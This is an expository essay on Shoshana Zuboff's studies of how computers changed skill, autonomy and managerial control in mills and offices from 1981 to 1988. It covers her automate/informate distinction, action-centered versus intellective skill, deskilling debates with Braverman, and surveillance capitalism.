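# Shoshana Zuboff on Autonomy and Human Capability under Digital Systems

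## Who Zuboff is and what she claims about autonomy and skill

Shoshana Zuboff, born in 1951, is an American social psychologist and an emeritus professor at Harvard Business School. Since 1981 she has studied how computers affect people, first those who work with them and later those whose behavior they record. Her best-known books are *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), about computers in factories and offices, and *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), about companies that gather data on people to predict and influence what they do. In both books she argues that digital systems can leave people less able to think and act for themselves, and she blames the institutions that use the systems more than the systems themselves.

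Zuboff earned a first degree in philosophy at the University of Chicago and a doctorate in social psychology at Harvard, and was among the first women tenured at Harvard Business School, according to a biographical note from Social Thought Radio. At Harvard she studied with B. F. Skinner, the psychologist who held that rewards and surroundings control behavior and that the self-governing person is an illusion. In *The Surveillance Business*, a critical account of her career, Rob Lucas thinks she has spent much of her intellectual life developing an answer to Skinner and is strongest there. While still a student, she also advised Venezuela's state telephone company on organizational change.

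The question behind Zuboff's first book came from a paper mill manager in 1981. In the small southern town where he ran the plant, he asked her whether everyone would end up "working for a smart machine" or whether there would be "smart people around the machine". She had no answer, and she returned to the town on and off for six years to look for one. She retells the story in the opening chapter of her 2019 book, where she asks the same question about a whole society instead of a workplace.

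Her first publication on the subject was a working paper for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work* (1981). An article followed in 1982 and the full study in 1988. She then changed direction with *The Support Economy* (2002), a hopeful book written with the businessman Jim Maxmin. She told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that it dealt with capitalism's move from mass consumption to the individual, when the technology to match supply with demand had finally arrived. Lucas calls it "a management consultant's utopia".

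Zuboff's hope did not last. From 2006 she interviewed entrepreneurs and staff at technology companies in the United States and Britain, and for several years she thought the practices that disturbed her were management lapses. A house fire destroyed her field notes, and by the time she resumed the work in 2011 she had come to think that the practices were the business itself. Her 2015 article "Big Other" set out the theory for scholars, and her 2019 book made it famous. The Gazette credits her with coining "surveillance capitalism" in 2014, though Lucas says that others used the term before her. In *Surveillance capitalism or democracy*, a 2022 article, she argues that companies that make money from human data also accumulate powers that belong to governments.

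According to a May 2022 Harvard Kennedy School profile, Zuboff's 2019 book had appeared in 26 languages, and she had received a lifetime achievement award from EPIC, a privacy organization. She has also received the Axel Springer Award, which Lucas notes had earlier gone to Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos.

### Two claims that come apart

The mill manager's question combines a worry about whether people will still know enough to be called "smart" with a worry about who will be serving whom. Zuboff makes a claim about each, and it helps to name them separately.

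On capability, Zuboff claims that people lose skill when systems take over their judgment and practice. The 1981 paper describes how this happens. Designers write down the rules that a skilled person follows and build them into a program. The more they settle in advance, the less anyone has to decide while doing the work. Where employees once made decisions, they now watch the program apply rules that somebody else chose. Skills that took a lifetime to build then go unused, or serve as a backup for when the machine fails.

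Zuboff argues, mainly in her 2019 book, that people lose self-direction when systems predict and steer them. A company that sells predictions about behavior does better when the predictions come true, and it can help them come true by influencing the behavior. Influence works best on people who do not notice it. Zuboff writes that "there is no autonomous judgment without awareness," because people who do not notice the influence can neither agree to it nor refuse it.

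Loss of skill and loss of autonomy can occur separately. A bank manager in the 1981 paper complained that new staff had "an inferior understanding of the banking business", because they had never seen the manual procedures that the computer replaced. Those clerks did not know banking as their predecessors had, but nobody was steering them toward hidden ends. Zuboff's example of Pokémon Go, a phone game that led players to restaurants and shops which had paid to attract them, illustrates the opposite case. If her description is right, a player who buys lunch in such a place has lost no skill, but someone else had an undisclosed influence on where he went.

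So the two claims need separate evidence. Researchers cannot tell who set clerks' goals from a test in which the clerks fail to do a calculation by hand, or judge people's competence from an experiment in which a message sends them to a certain shop.

Losses of skill and autonomy can still reinforce each other. The 1981 paper notes that people find it hard to challenge information when they do not understand how a system produced it. One data analyst in the paper, Linda Winthrop, distrusted her bank's system so much that she kept parallel records and reworked most of the figures by hand. This nearly doubled the time a report took, but it let her catch the system's errors. A colleague who had never learned the calculation could not have caught them, whether they were accidental or served someone's interest.

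### Deskilling, and the argument with Braverman

Deskilling can mean either that a job comes to require less skill or that a person loses skill.

Gerry Alvarez, a bill collector in the 1981 paper, kept his skill while his job changed. He had spent more than ten years getting to know his accounts and learning how to coax people into paying. His employer, a chain of discount stores, then installed a system that assigned accounts at random and updated the files every day, so no collector could get to know any account in depth. The job no longer required Alvarez's skill, and he felt that anyone could now do it. Thomas Lindstrom, an airline pilot in the same paper, complained similarly that on a good flight he had nothing to do but watch the controls. But a pilot who only watches for long enough may also lose some of his skill and fly worse when he has to take over. The new bank staff had no such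 skill to lose, because the computer did the work through which they would have learned it. Their case is a failure of skill formation, the process by which a learner acquires a skill in the first place.

Showing that a job needs less skill takes different evidence from showing that a person has lost skill. A researcher can study the job's tasks, hiring requirements or pay, but has to test what the person can do without the machine. General discussion tends to move from one claim to the other without separating them. Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, for instance, opens with gunpowder ending the employment of archers, then warns that artificial intelligence may lower the value of individual expertise and erode organizations' abilities. The first is an example of lost work rather than lost skill, since archers who lost their jobs could still shoot. Losing a skill is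 also not always harmful, and few people would want to bring back the copyists whom the printing press replaced.

When Zuboff began, the leading account of deskilling was *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) by Harry Braverman, an American Marxist who had trained as a coppersmith. Braverman argued that capitalist management tends to strip skill out of work. Managers study how skilled workers do a job, move that knowledge into a planning office, and hand the work back as small prescribed tasks. People who only carry out instructions are cheaper to hire and easier to control. Braverman found this method in the writings of Frederick Taylor, the engineer who founded "scientific management", and he thought office work was losing its skill as factory work had. Science for the People's *Unionized or Computerized*, an article about secretaries at computer terminals, applies the same reasoning. It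 argues that management's great problem is that workers resist giving up their skill and their authority over the work, and that the computer suits management's purpose very well.

Some of what Zuboff saw closely fits Braverman's argument. When she asked managers at the discount chain to explain the collection system's design, they said they had tried to put "Bill Smith's brains into the computer". Smith had run collections for thirty years, and the designers built in both his expertise and his belief that people no longer wanted to work.

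Unlike Braverman, Zuboff does not think technology had to deskill work. Lucas suggests reading her 1988 book as a non-Marxist contribution to the debate Braverman started, and Zuboff's website draws the contrast in similar terms. Earlier machinery replaced labor and deskilled jobs. Information technology can do that too, but it also *informates*, her word for turning activities and events into information that people can see and learn from. The same installation might therefore empty a job or make it more demanding, depending on what managers do with the information. The 1981 paper only sketches this alternative. It says that designers can make a system either serve judgment or replace it, that firms often never face the choice, and that the workers affected might take part in the design. A follower of Braverman would reply that managers do face the choice, but that profit and control decide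 it for them. This disagreement over how much freedom managers have is hard to settle with accounts of individual workplaces, because deskilling looks much the same from the shop floor whether a manager chose it or had no option.

### What autonomy means here

Autonomy is the capacity to form one's own purposes and act on them, without being covertly steered by others. Philosophers disagree about what makes a purpose one's own, and two of their accounts are relevant to Zuboff's claims.

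On the first account, people act autonomously when they act on motives they would endorse if they thought about them. Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known version of this idea in 1971, using the example of an unwilling addict, who wants the drug but does not want to act on that desire. But a skilled manipulator might plant a desire that the victim endorses too. John Christman and others have therefore added the condition that people must also be able to accept the desire once they learn how they acquired it. Covert steering often fails that test because it depends on people not finding out about it.

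Other philosophers, including Marina Oshana, think autonomy requires social conditions as well as reflection. A person needs real alternatives, some security, and enough standing to refuse without ruinous consequences. On this view, called the relational account, a contented servant who approves of every order is not autonomous, because the servant still lives at someone else's discretion.

Zuboff draws on both accounts without quite separating them. She defines autonomy by its Greek roots as "regulation by the self", and contrasts it with *heteronomy*, regulation by others. She is close to the first account when she writes about awareness, and closer to the second when she writes about contracts. She reports that a customer who refused the Nest thermostat's terms would lose the updates that kept it reliable. Two London scholars calculated that buying one thermostat could mean reviewing nearly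 a thousand contracts. These terms don't tamper with the customer's desires, but they leave the customer without a workable way to refuse.

Her definition does need some limit, since other people shape everyone's behavior all the time. Zuboff acknowledges this, noting that a classroom whose seats all face the teacher also channels attention. She objects to commercial steering because it escapes notice and because it serves the company instead of the person. Either can be true without the other. A cafeteria manager who puts the fruit salad in front of the pudding may influence students without their noticing, but for their own good, while an ordinary advertisement serves the seller and everybody knows it. Only the first objection concerns autonomy as defined here, since a person can be badly served and still be free.

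### "Technological autonomy"

In the philosophy of technology, "technological autonomy" usually means that technology follows its own course regardless of what people want. This is nearly the opposite of what the phrase seems to mean, which is human autonomy in a technological world.

The idea of autonomous technology owes most to Jacques Ellul, a French social theorist. Ellul wrote about "technique", his term for all the methods people have rationally arrived at in pursuit of efficiency, in every field from engineering to administration. He held that technique had come to obey its own laws. The political theorist Langdon Winner took up the notion in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) and used the title phrase as a label for every view on which technology has slipped out of human control. Winner saw the irony in the word "autonomous", since autonomy is a moral and political idea, and in Kant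 it describes a will that gives itself its own law. If machines now govern themselves, human will no longer governs them, and Ellul concluded that "there can be no human autonomy in the face of technical autonomy."

Winner called the idea "patently bizarre", at least on the surface, and wanted to know why so many sensible people believed it. He also cited objectors such as Seymour Melman, a critic of military spending, who thought the notion that people are captives of their weapons was self-defeating because it drew attention away from the officials who made the decisions. Winner also recalled that Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, had offered runaway technology as a partial excuse for the crimes of the Nazi regime.

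In the seventh chapter of the 2019 book, Zuboff uses the phrase "technological autonomy" to name a mistake. She quotes a scene from *The Grapes of Wrath* in which bank agents tell evicted farmers that the bank is a monster that men made and cannot control. She calls this the theme of "supposed technological autonomy" and cites Winner on how readily people accept it. She calls the attitude *inevitabilism*, the belief that a world of connected sensors is coming whatever anyone decides. Between 2012 and 2015 she asked 52 data scientists and engineers from 19 companies why so many people in their business talked this way. Nearly all of them regarded the talk as cover for commercial aims. She chose whom to interview, so their answers are weak evidence about the industry at large, but it is striking that insiders were so blunt. She concludes that men and women built the companies' system and can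 control it, and "merely choose not to do so". In an interview with John Naughton, *The goal is to automate us* (2019), she describes technology as the puppet and surveillance capitalism as the puppet master.

Andrew Burton-Jones's *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?*, a close reconstruction of the 1988 theory, finds that Zuboff gave information technology an "autonomous power to informate". Once a computer runs the work, it makes new information available, and managers cannot completely prevent this. On this reading, the technology forces managers to make a choice but does not determine what they choose. The 2019 book has a similar tension between choice and compulsion, with the market in place of the machine. Zuboff says that companies could stop, but she also describes them as "locked into" ever more behavior modification by competition, and says that Facebook cannot give up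 exploiting its users' emotions while its revenue depends on it. These claims are consistent only if the choice lies with the owners and lawmakers who decide which ways of making money to allow, and much less with the engineers and managers who work within them.

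## How computers changed skill in mills and offices, 1981 to 1988

Zuboff studied skill in workplaces that had recently switched to computers. Her 1981 working paper draws on field work in several large organizations that she did not name. The 1988 book is based on studies of eight workplaces, listed in Management Today's *I wouldn't bank on IT* (1988), a review that recommends the book but disputes its conclusions. Three were pulp mills, and one was a Bell System telephone company that repaired switching equipment at remote sites. One office handled dental insurance claims, and another transferred stocks and bonds. The other two were a drug company whose staff used an early computer conferencing network and the Brazilian offices of a multinational bank.

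Zuboff interviewed people at length and watched them work. According to another 1988 review, The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, a consulting job had let her see such changes firsthand. The reviewer noticed that she cared less about what the computers produced than about how it felt to work with them.

Skilled people seldom think about how they do familiar work, and Zuboff argued that they begin to notice only when something disrupts it (the passage is in 0xacab's page-numbered extracts from the book, *In the Age of the Smart Machine*). This was a reason to study workplaces during the changeover to computers, since a mill operator who had just lost the old way of working might describe it better than one who still had it.

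Interviews like these are good evidence of how a change works for the people involved. A clerk can explain why she entered work she hadn't done, which no productivity figure would reveal. Interviews are much weaker evidence of how much skill anyone lost, because people can feel less capable without being so, and confusion reported during a changeover may pass within a year. A researcher would also want to compare similar mills that had kept their old controls, to separate the computer's effect from that of new managers or staff cuts. Burton-Jones notes that Zuboff claimed a wide reach for her findings, offering what she called a "general appraisal", but a study of eight organizations can't show how often the changes she described happen, only that they do and how.

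### Who could refuse the computer

Only some of the people in the 1981 paper could ignore the new systems. At one bank, Zuboff found a system that did analysts' routine credit calculations. The bank's technologists thought it would free the analysts from the most mechanical part of the job, but six months later, none of the department's twenty analysts had ever used it. One of them asked, "Why should I let it do my thinking for me?" He explained that he knew the firm and the problem, and wrote down his calculations as he thought. For him, doing the arithmetic was part of judging the borrower.

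The refusal to use the system doesn't prove that it would have damaged anyone's judgment. Zuboff lists other reasons professionals avoided terminals: typing looked like secretaries' work, some feared losing their own secretaries, some didn't understand what the systems could do, and some worried about seeming dispensable. A tool that saves an analyst an hour of sums might also leave more time to think about the firm, but nobody used this one, so its effect on judgment is unknown.

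Account officers in a bank's marketing area resisted a new system that gave a complete profile of every account and assessed its profitability by the bank's own criteria. Top management expected them to welcome the feedback. The officers thought it left them less room for creative decisions, because they considered acting on incomplete information a large part of the art of banking. Zuboff sympathizes with them and calls the uncertainty a "free space" in which actions can feel inspired, but she grants that limited information also leads to errors. An officer may enjoy guessing without being good at it, so this case is better evidence that the officers lost discretion than that they lost skill.

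Planners kept their work but had a subtler problem. A staff analyst in a corporate planning department said that top managers rarely thought hard enough about the issues to criticize the computer models they relied on. Instead, in the analyst's words, "the model becomes the only thing that happens". Because a model accepts only certain inputs, managers who start with one tend to look only for information it can use. Zuboff adds that the forecasts can come true because managers act on them.

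The bill collectors had no such freedom to hold back, because their employer's scoring program now sent accounts to their screens one after another and kept the telephone time for each to a minimum. They no longer got up to consult files and hardly needed to move all day. They complained of mental strain, tired eyes and fatigue. A collector who had worked under both systems said the new one required a clear head, but "you don't need a memory and you don't need to think".

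Some collectors entered work they had not done. Their managers then saw high productivity figures on their screens that the monthly revenue did not match. Zuboff reads the faking as an attempt to recover some sense of mastery. Pressure explains it at least as well, since Gerry Alvarez, the collector who wanted to quit, thought faking was the only way to stop his supervisors from pressuring him.

Newspaper workers went further. Nellie Weymouth had operated a linotype, a large machine that cast lines of type in hot metal and required considerable craft judgment. After the conversion to computers, she typed text into a terminal. She and her colleagues spent their night shifts wondering how to bring the system down, and outwitting it became the most challenging part of the job. Their ingenuity suggests that they still had their skills after their work had stopped requiring them.

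### Work that nobody can see or touch

In Zuboff's view, the pilot, the collector, the data analyst and the typesetter all now read and manipulated electronic symbols instead of handling the things those symbols stood for. She calls this computer-mediated work, and thinks its abstraction causes problems separate from any that arise when a program takes over workers' decisions.

Part of the trouble is that the work becomes invisible. A linotype operator used to see each line of type as soon as the machine produced it. At the terminal, the operator did not know where the letters went or what the print would look like, and could only guess that somewhere people were printing a paper. Work also becomes intangible, because people can no longer touch what they work on. Alvarez said that if you can't touch a thing, "you don't really have it". Nurses watched patient information on terminals instead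 of visiting patients, and collectors no longer had account cards to write on.

Zuboff draws a practical consequence from these complaints. People can challenge a figure only if they have some other way of knowing about the thing it describes. Once everything they know about an account comes from the screen, they have nothing to check it against. Few of them understand the program either, so they don't question the information in ways that would expose its errors.

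Several people in the paper tried to keep an independent check on the computer. One bank branch installed a system that updated current accounts as soon as an operator typed in a transaction, but the staff went on writing out the old paper tickets, although top management urged them to stop. They first said they needed a backup. When pressed, the operations manager said people needed something they could put their hands on, or they could not be sure the system was correct. Linda Winthrop, the data analyst who reworked her figures by hand, had good reason to doubt the system, which sometimes mutilated or lost her data. But she also said she didn't feel she really knew the data until she had worked through it herself.

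A paper ticket records what the clerk meant to enter, and it reveals an error only if someone compares it with the balance the computer calculated. Winthrop's method was a stronger check because she repeated the calculation. But it took a lot of time, and a bank that had bought a computer to save time would not put up with it for long.

One auditor used to travel to his bank's branches, talk to the staff and examine the books, but now the figures came to him on a screen. He found it quicker to control some things but harder to define what he was looking for, and told Zuboff, "I may be auditing, but I don't feel like I'm auditing." Yet he also said that the job now took more imagination, because he had to build a picture of the system in his mind. His work, like the collectors', had become more abstract, but his had also become more demanding while theirs had become less so.

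Zuboff expected the collectors' experience to be more common than the auditor's. She thought more jobs would require close mental attention and still be boring. She cites a Swedish study that found more signs of stress, including high blood pressure, in office workers who spent most of the day at display screens than in those who did not. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot show that abstraction caused the stress. The paper also has no theory of why the auditor's and collectors' jobs changed in different ways, though Zuboff offered one in 1988.

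### Action-centered and intellective skill

The theory starts with physical work, which for most of history both taught people their trades and wore them out. Machines that spared workers the effort therefore tended to remove the chance to learn as well. The 0xacab extracts include Zuboff's example of James J. Davis, later the US Secretary of Labor, who learned to puddle iron (to stir molten metal in a furnace) as his father's helper. None of the puddlers had studied the chemistry in books, and they learned by doing the work in the heat of the furnace.

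Zuboff calls this kind of know-how *action-centered skill*. The criminologist Steinmetz (2022) applies her theory to computer crime in *Crime in the Age of the Smart Machine* and quotes her description of the four features of action-centered skill.

- **Sentience.** The skill relies on information "derived from physical cues", such as the color of hot metal or the feel of wet clay.
- **Dependence on action.** People develop the skill and show it in physical performance, and they usually can't put much of it into words.
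- **Dependence on context.** The skill has meaning only where the physical activity can take place. A puddler's knowledge is of little use away from a furnace.
- **Personalism.** There is a "felt linkage" between the worker and the work. The knowledge belongs to the person who has it, and a manual cannot easily stand in for that person.

Zuboff holds that such workers think as they act, but that a physical cue can guide their hands without explicit reasoning. An experienced puddler sees that the iron is ready, much as most people see that a friend is tired.

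Someone reading a number on a screen, by contrast, has to reason out what it refers to, how it relates to other numbers, and what it implies about the world outside the control room. Zuboff calls this ability *intellective skill* and gives it three components, which Steinmetz explains. *Abstraction* is understanding what the data stand for in the physical world. *Explicit inference* is reasoning from patterns in the data to a conclusion, including forming and testing hypotheses and building a mental model of the process. *Procedural reasoning* is going through the data in orderly steps. The auditor who had to picture how his bank's branches worked was doing all three without guidelines.

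Workers who lose action-centered skill do not automatically gain intellective skill; someone has to arrange for them to learn it. A computer can remove the need to feel the pulp without teaching anyone to interpret the readings. Operators also find it hard to carry over what they already know, because they have rarely had to put it into words. And a job may require neither skill, as the collectors' did. As long as the technology brings only deskilling, Zuboff writes, "there will be little probability of developing critical judgment" at the screen.

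Zuboff thinks training alone would not be enough. Burton-Jones, who supports each part of his reconstruction with passages from the book, finds that she makes competence and the chance to use it depend on each other. People develop intellective skill by interpreting data and acting on what they conclude, so an operator who has passed a course but is not allowed to change any settings will not get much better. She is also not confident that people will pick up the skill by themselves, and she expects it to develop "only haltingly" where the organization discourages learning.

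Burton-Jones also highlights a later stage, *intellective mastery*, in which the reasoning becomes tacit. An operator who once had to work out what a set of readings meant now recognizes it and has attention left over for improving the process. The person who compiled the 0xacab extracts unintentionally gives an example in a marginal note, writing that anyone who looks after a server can "feel" how heavily loaded it is from small delays in the terminal.

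This makes the contrast between the two skills less sharp. Experts of both kinds end up with a feel for their work that they would struggle to explain. They differ mainly in how they acquire it, since the person at the screen has to reason explicitly first. The bodily part of the theory also fits mills better than offices. One banker in the book said that the old bankers were bloodhounds who could smell an error, and that nobody could sniff the new technology, but this sense of smell is a figure of speech. The old bankers' skill probably came from years of reading accounts and talking to customers, and there is no obvious reason why years of reading screens could not produce something similar.

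### Automate and informate

Zuboff used another idea, *informating*, to explain where the material for intellective skill comes from. A computer can informate while it also *automates*, or does what a person used to do.

One system can do both because a computer has to handle information in order to act. A nineteenth-century loom only produced cloth, but a computer-controlled machine tool cuts metal and also produces information about the equipment, the process and the product. Supermarket scanners, an example that Management Today takes from the book, spare the cashier from typing in prices. They also record what each customer bought, and the store can use the records to manage its stock or study its market. The store gets these records even if the owner bought the scanners only to speed up the line.

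For this reason Zuboff treats informating as building on automation rather than as its opposite, and she calls automation "a necessary but not sufficient condition for informating". Her claim that automation is not sufficient is more convincing than her claim that it is necessary. The drug company's conferencing network had some 2,400 users, who typed out conversations they would otherwise have had in hallways or on the telephone. The network turned a great deal of talk into a record that others could read, but it automated very little existing work.

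The insurance and stock-transfer offices show that automation is not sufficient to make work more intellectual. Computers there converted much of the clerks' work into data, as they had in the mills. In one office, productivity rose by 105 percent, according to the passages in Burton-Jones. Many stock-transfer clerks saw that they could hardly make a mistake any more, and they needed less knowledge of the task. Clerks had to concentrate harder, and pressing the ENTER key often made them anxious because it completed a real transaction. Yet their work did not become more intellectual. Zuboff argues that this was because managers and designers had chosen to emphasize automation, so the information existed but the clerks' jobs gave them no use for it.

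Office workers and mill workers therefore had almost opposite experiences of the same technology. The Christian Science Monitor points out that mill work became less physical, while many office workers found their jobs more mechanical and felt chained to their desks. This difference suggests that the effect of computers on skill depends partly on what the job was like before and on what managers then ask people to do.

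### From the mill floor to the control room

At Piney Wood, one of the three mills, operators sat in upholstered swivel chairs before terminals set into polished oak cabinets, on slate-gray carpet. The 0xacab extracts describe the decor in detail, down to the wheat-colored fabric on the walls. The room was cleaner and safer than the mill floor, but it put operators a long way from the pulp.

Suppose the pulp in one of the mill's tanks is getting too thick. Mill workers had known pulp by touch and smell, so an operator on the floor might have felt the change, perhaps before being able to say what it was. The operator would have let in some water, felt the pulp again and adjusted the valve until it seemed right. This example includes each feature of action-centered skill. The operator learned the state of the pulp through the senses and judged it while working on it. The judgment made sense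 only at that tank, and a less experienced colleague could not have borrowed it.

In the control room, the same operator sees a number rise and has to begin with abstraction, connecting the display with a real place. An engineer quoted by Management Today said that when operators see a dash on the screen, they have to relate it to a room 25 feet square and 24 feet high, full of pulp. They also have to decide whether to believe the number, because a faulty sensor can produce the same reading as a tank of thick pulp, and only thick pulp needs more water. At first many operators did not believe the readings, which led to what the review calls a "crisis of trust".

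The operator must then reason explicitly about the cause. The pulp may be too thick because the water supply has fallen, or because more fiber is coming in. If the water supply is the cause, the water-flow reading should be low. If that reading is normal and readings from earlier in the process are high, the trouble probably started there. If no other reading has changed, a faulty sensor is the most likely explanation. On the mill floor, the operator never had to spell out these possibilities, and feeling the pulp by hand would have shown at least whether the sensor was wrong.

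The operator then has to act without seeing the result, which is why procedural reasoning matters. A careful operator changes one setting, predicts how the readings should change, allows time for the pulp to move through the plant, and checks. Changing three things at once may fix the problem without revealing what caused it. Operators in Zuboff's mills wondered what "mashing a button" really accomplished, and she describes their continual doubt about whether they had done anything at all.

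Computer suppliers hoped to help by adding more graphics. Operators made do with closed-circuit television of the floors they used to walk, and with mental pictures. Better pictures help people see what a reading refers to, but not why it has changed. To understand that, operators would need to learn how the process works and why the system organizes it as it does. Zuboff wanted them to have this training before the changeover. For the thick pulp, it might include tracing the flow of water and fiber through the plant, comparing readings with samples taken on the floor, and working through data from past faults. Operators would also need time to discuss the data together. Burton-Jones cites passages in which Zuboff says that people often have to pool their insights to interpret it well.

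At one mill, operators who had worked by feel began using the system to turn their guesses about the cost of the process into hard figures, which was a gain in capability. But The Christian Science Monitor reports that some operators came to rely on the computer so completely that they could not recognize a problem on the floor unless it appeared on their screens. At the most advanced mill, operators lost concentration so badly that managers had them write logs of their work, although everyone knew the computer already kept a record.

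Experience on the floor may also have helped the first operators more than it seemed. Zuboff thought that the first step in understanding data was being able to connect it with real things. People who had walked through the pulp room could do this from memory, unlike those hired straight into the control room. A mill might therefore do well for years after the changeover by relying on skills it no longer taught, then run into trouble as the older operators retired. The bank manager who complained in 1981 that new staff had never seen the manual procedures was describing a similar problem. Interviews during the changeover could not show whether it also happened in the mills.

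### Deskilling as one of two outcomes

In the opening pages of *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), Zuboff describes deskilling as one of two possible outcomes of computerizing work. In the first, organizations put the intelligence into the machine at the expense of human judgment. Workers become dependent, docile and secretly cynical, and most jobs become routine and isolated. In the second, leaders recognize that the technology calls for new skills and spend money on developing them. Work still becomes more abstract, but employees learn to exercise judgment over the machines, and a wide range of them can contribute more than before. The old bodily skills lose importance in both outcomes.

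Zuboff's evidence leans toward the gloomier outcome. The Christian Science Monitor's reviewer found the book's tone more upbeat than its findings, and Management Today observed that the technology "came unstuck" even in her most hopeful cases. The mill with the cost figures shows that workers can gain a new kind of skill, but none of the eight workplaces seems to have sustained the better outcome across a whole organization. The book is therefore much stronger evidence that this outcome is possible than that it is likely.

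The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that Zuboff believed the need for efficiency would, in the long run, lead most companies to involve employees in discussing and solving problems. She is more guarded in a passage of her book quoted by Burton-Jones, where she says that the value of informating depends on how much a business needs learning and innovation. If it needs little of either, she says, automating is likely to be the most feasible strategy. Managers of a mill whose process is not fully understood have a reason to want operators who can reason about the data. Managers of an office that handles the same form over and over may have no such reason, and could let clerks' skills decline without losing money.

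## Why managers used computers for control, and how the 1988 theory held up

Zuboff also saw managers hold back learning that was making their company money. At Tiger Creek, one of the pulp mills, operators could see on their screens what the process cost, and they used the figures to run it more profitably. Their managers then resisted leaving the operators in control of the cost system. In a passage of the 1988 book that Burton-Jones reproduces, an operator says the managers were concerned about job security because, unlike the operators, they had no union. By the operator's account, they needed "to be able to show something", so they took over what the operators had been doing.

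Much of the second half of *In the Age of the Smart Machine* is about why managers used computers for control. Zuboff argues that managers valued both profit and their claim to know more than the people they supervised, and that computers threatened this claim.

### Knowledge, authority and technique

Zuboff sets out three dilemmas that follow from computerizing work. Operators in the control room faced the *dilemma of knowledge* when they had to learn from data what they had once known by touch and smell. Workers would face this dilemma even if their managers treated them well.

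Managers face a *dilemma of authority* because they had based their right to give orders partly on understanding the business better than workers did. Once a computer informates the work, an operator can study the same figures as the plant manager and may come to understand the process better. Teaching operators to do this is risky for managers, because people who learn also ask questions. In one passage about managers who cannot answer them, the question is "what gives them the right to manage?" One manager admitted fearing that "if we quit controlling things, the organization will fall apart". Managers therefore have a reason to limit training and to use the computer mainly to automate, even where more skilled workers would be worth the expense.

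Withholding training does not solve the problem, because the computer still records whatever people do through it. This produces the *dilemma of technique*. By "technique" Zuboff means the practical methods of monitoring and shaping behavior that managers fall back on when their authority looks fragile. Managers who no longer trust workers to obey can check on them using the records of who did what and when, and they hope this will strengthen their authority. She argues that it usually weakens their authority further, because workers can tell that their managers don't trust them.

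### The information panopticon

Zuboff compares the monitored workplace to the Panopticon, a prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed so that guards could watch all the prisoners without being seen. The Los Angeles Times review quotes the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who wrote that the design gives a prisoner a sense of "conscious and permanent visibility that assures the automatic functioning of power". The guards don't have to look very often, because prisoners who cannot tell whether anyone is watching will behave as if someone is. Zuboff thinks a computer record can affect employees similarly, and that they may anticipate a manager's expectations so keenly that knowing they are visible is enough to make them conform.

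Zuboff had described in 1981 how such a record could end informal bargaining between workers and supervisors. Supervisors on the floor saw only part of the work, and workers bargained with them over the rest. A crew might agree to a fast morning in return for a slower afternoon, or finish its quota in forty-five minutes to gain ten minutes for coffee. A computer that logs output second by second leaves no room for these bargains, and it limits the foreman's discretion as much as the crew's.

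Workers had mixed reactions to the monitoring. One in the 1988 book enjoyed "the invisible presence of the foreman", who was there if needed but otherwise easy to ignore, while another found hourly checks "kind of scary". At one mill, a program called the Overview System showed managers how operators performed, and the operators wondered whether it would make the place unbearable or more just. According to Management Today, it prevented arbitrary punishments. So a record may protect workers from an unfair boss, but only if they can see it and use it to argue back, which is why Zuboff insists on equal access to the data.

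She found a milder version of the problem in the drug company's conferencing network. In *When All the Chips Are Down* (1989), a review of the book, Bernhard Wilpert notes that playful use of the network created zones of freedom inside the company. But the network also gave managers a new way to see what people were saying to one another. Management Today reports that staff took every remark managers made on the screen as policy or an order.

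### How control feeds on itself

Zuboff thinks managers and workers can trap each other in a loop. Managers limit workers' discretion because they don't trust them to be smart enough, and the workers respond by withdrawing. The managers then see a lack of initiative, which seems to justify further limits. She calls this a "Laingian knot", after R. D. Laing, a psychiatrist who wrote about relationships in which each person's way of coping provokes the other.

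The case of the 1981 bill collectors shows how such a loop can start. The designers who built Bill Smith's expertise into the collection system also built in his low opinion of workers, leaving the collectors as little to decide as possible. Anyone who shared that opinion could take the collectors' faked entries as proof of it, even though the collectors cheated because the system kept sending them new accounts no matter how many they finished.

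Zuboff writes that many managers first respond to such trouble by seeking more control, and that employees then look harder for ways around it. She offers this as a general pattern and does not report what the discount chain's managers did next, so that case documents only part of the pattern. An office worker in the same paper described people withdrawing more quietly, by leaving mistakes in the computer because correcting them involved so much red tape. The worker hoped that managers would "give us back the jobs" when they saw how bad the information was.

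In 1988 Zuboff explained more fully how bad information gets into a system and stays there. Foremen at one company altered the data on their own crews because they did not trust their superiors to interpret it correctly. The superiors still treated the figures as fact because the figures met a need for certainty, although many people had reason to doubt the data. Someone at another site complained that the system could not convey "the heartbeat of the plant". Managers who use data to tighten control may therefore know less about the work than they did when they walked around. Here Zuboff differs from Braverman, who thought tighter control served owners well.

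### The remedy and its reviewers

Zuboff's 1981 proposals were fairly modest. She suggested that managers let the people a system would affect help design it and, where harm seemed unavoidable, compensate them with training, clearer career ladders or more say in other decisions.

In 1988 Shoshana Zuboff wanted organizations in which workers would learn to reason from data, see the same data as their managers, and have the authority to act on what they found. Pay and job definitions would have to change too, since people often interpret data best together and nobody can be ordered to think hard. Her website describes this as a move from a division of labor to a *division of learning*. In her 1988 version of the idea, colleagues learn from one another and power shifts to wherever the task requires it. She expected piecemeal reform to fail, and the multinational bank's experience helps explain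 why. The bank wanted teamwork around a shared database but kept incentives for individual performance, which, according to Management Today, frustrated the teamwork.

This remedy requires managers to give up the advantage they have been defending. Zuboff appeals to their vision but also expects competition to force some of them to adopt it. Her reviewers mostly doubted that companies would go along. Publishers Weekly's 1988 notice, *In Age of Smart Mach*, reports that she considered the optimistic outcome far from inevitable, which partly answers the charge that she was naive.

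Management Today's reviewer called her explanation "too subjective" because it blamed the mishaps on managers' fear of losing authority and never considered that the ordinary pursuit of profit might lie behind them. The claim that she never considered profit is unfair. In a passage reproduced by Burton-Jones, Zuboff says that perhaps the most compelling pressure toward automation is "the web of economic logic" in which managers work, since they can often justify spending on technology only if it replaces labor. Tiger Creek also counts against the reviewer's explanation, because leaving the operators alone would have been more profitable. But it is only one mill, and the two motives would be hard to tell apart elsewhere.

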